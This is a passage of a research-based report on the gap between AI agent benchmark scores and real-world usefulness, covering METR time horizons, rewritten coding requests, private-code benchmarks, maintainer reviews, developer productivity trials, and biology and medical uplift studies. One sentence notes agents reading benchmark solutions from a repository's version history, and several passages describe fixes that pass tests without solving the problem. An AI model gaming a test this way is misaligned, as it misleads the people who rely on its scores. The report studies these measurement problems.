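Agents improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. If that pattern holds, the suite overstates what agents can do at any given time but not how fast they are improving. Forecasts depend more on the rate of improvement than on the current level. Kwa and colleagues calculate that agents would reach a one-month horizon about 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double. But no task in the messy group scores above 8 for messiness, so the results don't establish whether progress is slower on work like writing a research paper.

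Progress has been less even across kinds of work. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 30 agent benchmarks and found that programming improved fastest, while office workflows remained the hardest group. The collection has no messiness score. Marking rules may explain part of the difference between the groups. One legal benchmark in the office group has about 60 checks per task, and an agent must pass them all. An agent that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete fewer than 5% of the tasks.

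### Whose time the horizon measures

A time horizon also depends on which people METR timed and which of their attempts it counted. For HCAST, METR used 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460 and discarded the failures, which often made up more than half of attempts on the longer tasks. Counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people would need 3, 5 and 20 hours for a task, and the third gives up. The geometric mean, which METR uses, is 3.9 hours for the two who finish and would be 6.7 hours for all three. An agent that completes the task is credited with the shorter time, which lowers its horizon, while the lack of messy tasks raises it.

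The team left out the failures because some people lacked the right expertise, and because the pay scheme encouraged them to guess or give up early so that they could move on to another task. The people's time horizon, calculated the same way as the agents', was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low.

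The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, so they took longer than someone who knows the code would. METR tested this effect on six tasks from one of its own code repositories, without first checking that a program could mark them. Outside contractors tried four of the tasks and took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. All three models scored zero on three of the six tasks. In another case, maintainers took under five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, while a contractor took 93 minutes and the models failed in about 30 attempts. If the ratio from these few cases held generally, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would correspond to between 6 and 22 minutes of a maintainer's time.

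METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but only 5 of them last 16 hours or more, and the best agents have reached that length. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. One extra success on those five tasks raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on which five METR included.

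### Formal issues rewritten as short requests

An experiment can show what causes agents to fail by changing one feature of a task and keeping the rest the same. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) did this with the wording of coding tasks. It first compared 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, with at most a few extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. Most of the others also gave details such as steps to reproduce a bug or the behaviour the developer wanted. The real requests were mostly casual, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

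The team then used a language model to rewrite 381 benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests, keeping only the kinds of information that developers usually give. The code, the official fix and the tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted each version of every task three times, using the same simple agent program.

| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change, bug fixes | Change, new features |
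|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 points | −5.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 points | −4.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 points | −4.2 points |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 points | −2.5 points |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 points | −6.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 points | −0.5 points |
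| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 points | −2.8 points |

The average drop was 6.4 points. The ranking also changed a little, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second. The stronger models did not lose less than the weaker ones, but the study included none of the leading models of mid-2026, so their drop is unknown.

The earlier study *Saving SWE-Bench* also turned benchmark tasks into the kind of request users make, but according to Kim and colleagues it changed several properties of a description at once. To separate their effects, they tested four of the models on further versions. Casual wording alone made no clear difference. For bug fixes, removing the extras, the details of the user's system and the steps that reproduce the bug lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the statement of what the software should do lowered it by another 8 points, a clear drop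 for all four models. For new features, removing the reason for the request lowered success by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one model.

So the missing information caused most of the drop, and the informal style caused little or none. But some of the drop may come from the marking, because a short request allows several reasonable fixes and the tests may accept only one. A programmer given the same short request could fail for the same reason, but Kim and colleagues did not test people. In practice, the agent could ask for details, or the developer could correct it afterward. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) studies agents that can interact with the user in this way, and also pairs full and vague versions of SWE-bench Verified issues.

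The choice of tasks may also have increased the drop. To build every version, the team needed descriptions that contained all the relevant kinds of information, and only 403 of the 1,229 did. Kim and colleagues report that the selected tasks were no easier or smaller than the rest. But their descriptions had the most information to lose, so the average drop across the whole benchmark could be smaller.

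The experiment measures how wording affects benchmark scores, which is only one part of the difference between those scores and success in real use. Developers may send agents easier work than the benchmark contains, or write a short request because the code makes the intended behaviour obvious. Either could make an agent succeed more often on real requests than on the rewritten tasks.

### Office tasks with less context

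Patwardhan and colleagues, who created GDPval, ran a similar experiment on office work. They shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the supplied files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse than with the full prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The paper plots the drop but doesn't give a number for it in the text. The experiment also used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates are not comparable with the published GDPval scores.

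This is causal evidence that missing context hurts GPT-5, but weaker evidence that GDPval overstates success on real requests. Patwardhan and colleagues report that expert graders rated about 89% of the original tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and about 8% as underspecified. If those ratings are right, the shortened prompts may be vaguer than most real ones. GDPval also compares a model's work with a professional's. The team describes collecting new work only from GPT-5, so the professionals had presumably worked from the full instructions. Giving professionals the short prompts too would show how much of the drop is specific to the model.

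### Public and private code

All the rewritten coding tasks come from code that anyone can read online, while most companies keep their code private. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tested agents on both kinds of code. Their public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, and their commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases bought from startups. This is the closest parallel in agent testing to comparing web photographs with commissioned ones, because the commercial set contains code its owners had never put online. But the commercial set's properties were not assigned at random, unlike the rooms and poses in ObjectNet.

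The benchmark's tasks are untidy in that they require larger code changes, but their instructions are tidy. Its makers excluded tasks that change fewer than ten lines, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines changed. They also had people add missing information to each description, list the detailed requirements and, where necessary, give the names that the tests expect.

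GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, a drop of 26 points. Claude Sonnet 4 fell 34 points, from 42.7% to 9.1%. Both drops are far too large to be due to chance. The two models were almost level on public code, but GPT-5 was well ahead on commercial code. Deng and colleagues interpret the low commercial scores as a sign that company codebases are hard to navigate.

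Contamination could also explain part of the gap. Deng and colleagues chose projects whose licences restrict commercial reuse, which they expect to deter AI companies from training on them, but a licence does not stop a web crawler. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models such as o3-mini did worse on issues from outside the original SWE-bench, so memory may well help on familiar projects. Agents can also find an answer during the test. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific model, reports a change to SWE-bench Pro's official setup to stop agents from reading the solution in the code's version history.

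*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found faults in most of the public tasks. Outsiders cannot check the commercial tasks because the code is private, but if a higher share of those are faulty, that would also widen the gap.

The two sets of scores may not come from the same conditions either. Deng and colleagues report a limit of 50 turns for all models and, for some of their analysis, a spending cap of $2 per task. They do not state whether the cap applied to the commercial results. If it applied only to those results, it would have exaggerated the gap. The gap of 26 to 34 points is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of private code alone.

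A programmer new to a company's code would probably struggle too, as METR's contractors did, but the published comparison includes no human results. Timing programmers on both sets would show whether private code is especially hard for agents. Deng and colleagues also hold back a third set of 858 tasks, which resemble the public ones but come from 12 other open-source projects. Running the same models on these tasks, under the same limits, would help separate the causes. If the models did as badly as on the commercial tasks, tuning to the published tasks would be a likelier explanation than private code. If they did as well as on the public set, such tuning could explain little of the gap, but contamination could still matter because the models may have trained on the open-source code itself.

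## Expert review: agent work judged by the people who would use it

Most of the coding results so far count a fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. Before the maintainers of a software project *merge* a fix, which means making it part of the project's code, they also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave everything else working. Researchers have asked maintainers to judge agents' work, and the maintainers approved much less of it than passed the tests.

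### Grading gap and sampling gap

Most agent benchmarks include a task only if a program can grade it. This rule excludes other work and limits scores on the remaining tasks to the qualities the program checks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged both effects, writing that automatic scoring tends to reduce open-endedness and "the need for sensible value judgments" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

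Let $y$ be an agent's chance of passing the automatic grader on a task, and $q$ its chance of producing work that the user would accept. Write $E_B$ for an average over the benchmark's tasks and $E$ for an average over the target population. Then

$$E_B[y] - E[q] = \underbrace{(E_B[y]-E_B[q])}_{\text{grading gap}} + \underbrace{(E_B[q]-E[q])}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

The *sampling gap* is the selection bias in the covariance identity, with $q$ in place of $y$. The *grading gap* would exist even if the benchmark were a perfect random sample of real work. For the hypothetical agent whose benchmark score was 22 points too high, the whole error was a sampling gap, because the grader made no mistakes.

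When experts review work on a benchmark's own tasks, they measure only the grading gap, because the tasks stay the same. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on human judges, so their grading gaps should be small, but their sampling gaps can still be large.

### Maintainers review agents' fixes

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study of the grading gap on SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Agents had passed the tests about as often on these issues as on the full set, so the sample was not unusually easy or hard.

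The maintainers reviewed the fixes on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They did not know whether a person or an agent had written a fix. They accepted each fix or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

Of the 296 fixes, 265 had passed the automatic grader. METR counted every fix that failed the grader as one that the maintainers would reject, and used the 31 that had failed to check this assumption. Those 31 fixes covered 27 issues, and the grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of those issues.

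Reviewers can be harsh or inconsistent, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR treats this as the score of a perfect agent and divides the agents' merge rates by it. The grader passes all the human fixes, so its scores need no adjustment.

The gap between the grader and the maintainers averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, which implies an average test score of about 57.6% and an average merge rate of about 22.7%. The adjustment divides the merge rate by 0.68, raising it to 33.4%. On these averages, the maintainers rejected about 60% of the fixes that passed the tests, or 42% after the adjustment, which METR's summary rounds to "roughly half".

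The 24.2-point gap has a standard error of 2.7, but this was calculated as if the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes were exact. With only 47 human fixes, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap would vanish if the maintainers had accepted only about 39% of the human fixes.

METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting a fix as a pass if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes passed, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers' fussiness over small details does not explain the original result.

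However, the human fixes are a selected group, because each had already satisfied a reviewer, often after revisions. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback. People's first drafts might do much worse than 68%. METR therefore does not present the gap as a comparison between agents and people, or as proof that agents cannot write mergeable code. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

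### Reasons for rejection

Some rejected fixes worked but had poor code quality, for instance because they were too long or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. Still others did not solve the problem in the issue even though they had passed the tests, so the grader had wrongly counted them as working.

The mix of faults differed between models, so the choice of grader can affect which model looks better. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests about equally often, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. METR also converted both kinds of result into 50% time horizons.

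| Model | Reviewed fixes that had passed the tests | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons differ much more than the success rates because success falls slowly with task length on this benchmark. A moderate drop in success greatly shortens the task length at which agents succeed half the time. METR warns that the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, so the exact horizons are unreliable.

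### Whether the gap is growing

The agents' merge rates rose more slowly than their test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). If this difference is real, benchmarks overstate progress as well as current ability. But METR calls the evidence weak, and the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the best on the benchmark when it came out, cuts the difference to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores on Sphinx and pytest but faster on scikit-learn, though they were lower than test scores in all three projects.

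METR's five merge rates cannot show that language models went over a year without improving at programming, since each rate comes from about 95 issues and could be off by 8 points or so before any adjustment. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless draws that conclusion because a flat line predicts the rates better than a rising one. Merge rates also miss partial progress. The rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many fixes that would have failed the tests became fixes whose only fault was poor code quality.

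Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, argues that if capabilities double every three to six months, agents will soon close even a tenfold gap, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This holds only if the agents' work improves by the maintainers' standard about as fast as it does by the tests, and METR's data don't show whether it does.

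### How realistic the reviews were

The maintainers lacked *continuous integration*, the automatic checks that normally run on each proposed change and would catch some formatting faults before a maintainer saw them. The issues were also old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human fix already in the project. All the agents' fixes came from one agent program run by Epoch AI, and that program tends to score lower than the model developers' own.

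A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents had written to make software run faster. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Maintainers can therefore accept work that fails at its main purpose, especially when checking it requires careful measurement.

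### An earlier study with larger changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 issues from two projects. The issues came from METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed and took maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged none of the attempts mergeable.

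Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. In one, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The function passed all 26 test cases but was longer than necessary and did not use a helper function the project already had. METR estimated that the four passing attempts would need 26 minutes of repair on average, so they would still have saved a developer some time.

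Zero out of four is weak evidence about the size of the gap. Even if maintainers would merge half of such work, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. The earlier study also had no human baseline, and its reviewers were neither maintainers nor blind to authorship. But its human fixes were much larger, averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17 in the later study, and its reviewers expected tests and documentation. Both differences could widen the grading gap on substantial work, compared with the small fixes that dominate SWE-bench Verified.

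To compare the two kinds of grading, METR had to choose issues whose developers had written many good tests. It notes that such issues may be more clearly scoped than ordinary ones. This design can measure the grading gap only on tasks that a program can grade, so it cannot measure the sampling gap that comes from leaving out other tasks.

### Newer models

The newest model in the March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, includes no repeat of the study with newer models.

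The closest substitute comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed the conditions a fix must meet before they would merge it. Tests and language models check these conditions, and a fix that fails an essential one scores zero.

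One task asks for a new function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the code would go wrong if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, so the fix failed.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the launch in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Assuming the same settings gave its best score on each set, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. Even with the same model and grading rules, the score depends heavily on which tasks the builders keep. Because the 13.4% comes from only the hardest tasks, it does not mean that maintainers would reject 87% of the model's everyday work.

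FrontierCode does not replicate METR's study. It reports weighted quality scores rather than merge rates, no maintainer reviews the finished fixes blind, and its maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. The benchmark suggests that faults that tests miss still occurred in mid-2026, but it does not estimate how much the grading gap on SWE-bench Verified has changed.

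Usage records include newer models but measure something different. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found no significant change in merge rates when developers switched to models that scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Before the switch, about 95% of their pull requests already merged within a week, so the rate had little room to rise.

### Agents and unpublished research questions

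Some work can't be graded automatically. A program can check whether a model trains faster, but not whether a research question deserves a different approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work with what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent could not have found the results online or in its training data.

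They used the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was whether one can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data whose correct answers are unknown. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access.

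The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, then dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. The grader called this conclusion "a huge leap".

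Feedback from AI reviewers did not fix the projects' problems. The reviewers made some of the same criticisms as the human graders, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both projects finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. To check whether their setup was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent program. That agent used better data but also failed to make a new contribution, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

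The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. The study had no human comparison like METR's 47 human fixes, such as a paper by researchers given the same six days. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. These biases could easily turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but they explain scores of 1 and 2 less convincingly, particularly since the AI reviewers also mostly recommended rejection.

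Both agents did the engineering without producing good research, which is enough to show that the engineering alone is not sufficient. But two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents succeeded on a third of such questions, they would still fail both questions in a sample of two 44% of the time. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol makes it less likely that one model or program caused the failure, but it did not test a new question. The team also chose questions from papers aimed at a top conference, and agents might do better on routine research that needs less originality.

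The two rejections are evidence about tasks that benchmarks with automatic graders leave out. They also do not measure a grading gap, because no automatic score exists for the same work. Estimating the sampling gap from them would require many more questions and some idea of how much AI research is this open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is this open-ended and how much consists of improving a well-defined measure, which agents already do well.

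## Trials and records of actual use

Maintainers' reviews show whether an agent's work is good enough to accept, but not whether the agent helps developers. A developer may save an hour by using an agent even if its fix is rejected, or may spend longer checking an accepted fix than writing it would have taken. Researchers measure the benefit with randomized trials, in which they randomly assign who may use AI, or for which tasks. The results depend on the people and their tools as well as on the model, so a disappointing trial does not prove that the benchmarks were biased toward easy items.

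### Programmers on their own projects

METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), used tasks from developers' own lists of work. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed bug fixes, features and other tasks, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers finished 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 of them with AI allowed. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

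The trial measured the change in working time:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1$$

| Estimate | Change in working time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI, but still believed that it had sped them up. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could be small. The unadjusted ratio of average times shows a 34% slowdown, but the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

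Benchmark results at the time looked better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the agent program OpenHands, solved 43% of SWE-bench Verified, but that score is compatible with a slowdown. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and trying AI first takes 20 minutes of prompting and checking. If the AI's work is usable 40% of the time, the job takes an average of 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 minutes, slightly less than by hand. If it is usable only 20% of the time, the average is 68 minutes, a 13% slowdown. METR's staff had judged the agent's fixes for issues from this same trial unfit to merge even when they passed the tests. A gap like that between passing tests and being usable could turn an expected time saving into a loss.

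The developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who knew when it would help could have avoided the slowdown. Becker and colleagues list five likely causes: over-optimism about the AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier.

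The choice of tasks probably matters too. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers could see the tests and wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. That small exercise is much more like a benchmark item than a change to a million-line project is. But the participants also differed, so METR's trial can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the tasks. In that trial, AI slowed developers more on the work they knew best, and a newcomer to the same project might have gained time.

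### The tasks that developers withheld

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened working time by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval for the change, −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). METR calls these results unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing.

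Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any job that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI only after developers had submitted them, so the comparison was fair for the submitted tasks but excluded the ones held back.

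Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% for 70% of a developer's tasks and by 60% for the other 30%, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true overall saving is 21.5%. If the developer withholds two-thirds of the tasks with the 60% saving from a trial, the measured saving will be about 12%. The covariance is negative here because a task's chance of inclusion falls as the benefit of AI rises. Benchmarks that need clear, checkable tasks tend to have the opposite bias.

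Some developers also abandoned tasks after the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it, which undermines the randomization. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest to do by hand, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work. Some developers ran several agents at once and did other things while waiting, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

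METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speedup, though the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to account for the missing data. It gives the withheld tasks half the weight, makes other assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. The true speedup could be higher, since nobody timed the withheld tasks. Some developers report far larger gains, but the first trial showed that such reports can be very inaccurate.

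The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup, which fits the improvement in coding agents over 2025. But the size of the change is unknown, because there were only ten developers, their pay was lower and the choice of tasks was different.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written biology tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test with its expert-written questions, leave out laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 leading models were beating experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. It describes a trial that tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work.

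Researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. The five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was completing the three core ones: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

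Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The team had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. At the observed rates, a doubling of the odds would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time.

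The individual tasks show signs of a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis makes better use of the data than the main comparison, but it was planned only after seeing the results, and its interval still includes no effect.

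These results are not directly comparable to a score on a virology test. The test measures how often a model answers correctly, while the trial measures how much the model adds to what a person can find online. A model could answer every question correctly and add nothing if a video taught the same skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Two explanations for the weak result are hard to separate. One is item selection, since the written tests omit manual skills such as keeping cells free of contamination. The other is interaction, since novices may ask poor questions and fail to notice bad answers. The trial has some evidence of the second, because 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, though the sample was small. In the DNA task, the models themselves often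 gave wrong sequences and materials. Having the same novices take the written test with a model's help would show how much performance is lost in the interaction, with no lab work involved.

The distinction matters for *dangerous-capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards or holding a model back. A company that relies on written tests may conclude that its model gives novices substantial help before it does. For a safety test, that may be the less serious mistake. The opposite mistake would be to treat the trial's 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that models are safe, because the trial could easily have missed a real benefit and its models date from mid-2025. For most of the trial, the newest models were of the same generation as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end.

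The trial's participants are also an imperfect sample of the people a threshold concerns. Most were undergraduates working alone for eight weeks, while a determined attacker might have more time, training or help. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

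### Members of the public with medical questions

A trial of medical advice comes closer to separating the effects of interaction from those of item selection, because it tested models and people on the same cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten written scenarios. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The trial randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

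| Who answered | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% |

The rate of naming a relevant condition fell by about 26 points in the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants using AI. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

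Part of the 60-point gap comes from how the case reached the model, and none of it comes from a different choice of cases. When tested alone, the models read a complete account written by doctors, while participants decided for themselves what to mention. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Benchmarks of coding agents have the same weakness when they supply details that a real request would omit.

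Users were not solely responsible for the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Shorter lists are also less likely to include a relevant condition, so the scores of people and models are not quite comparable.

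Existing benchmarks would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but its users were right less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than the human participants did.

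The trial doesn't show how people with real symptoms would fare. Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right course of action, which excludes doubtful cases. Participants were not ill and earned £2.25. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The trial does show that interaction alone can produce a gap of tens of points, so a gap of that size in another field need not mean that easy items were selected for the benchmark.

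### OpenAI's records of its own research

Companies also have records of what their staff ask agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks from the company's researchers between January and July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates rose over the period, but researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

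In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam counted only successes without intervention. Agents succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes, and results in July were little better than in the earlier months. METR estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 12 times as long. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he concedes that the comparison is not like for like.

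| | METR's estimate | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, mostly software, with written instructions | Whatever researchers gave to agents |
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic | OpenAI's models over seven months |
| Task length | Mostly timed attempts by skilled people new to the task | Estimated time for a person |
| Success | A program marks the result | An AI classifier judges the outcome, and OpenAI drops uncertain cases |
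| Human help | None | Available, but Naam counts a task that needed it as a failure |

Given these differences, the factor of 12 cannot be attributed to selection bias. The way task length was measured could explain all of it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of the same code, and dividing three hours by those ratios gives 10 to 36 minutes, a range that includes OpenAI's 15 minutes. The ratios come from only four tasks, and OpenAI's report does not make clear whether its time estimates assume someone who knows the code. If they do, the two horizons may be nearly the same.

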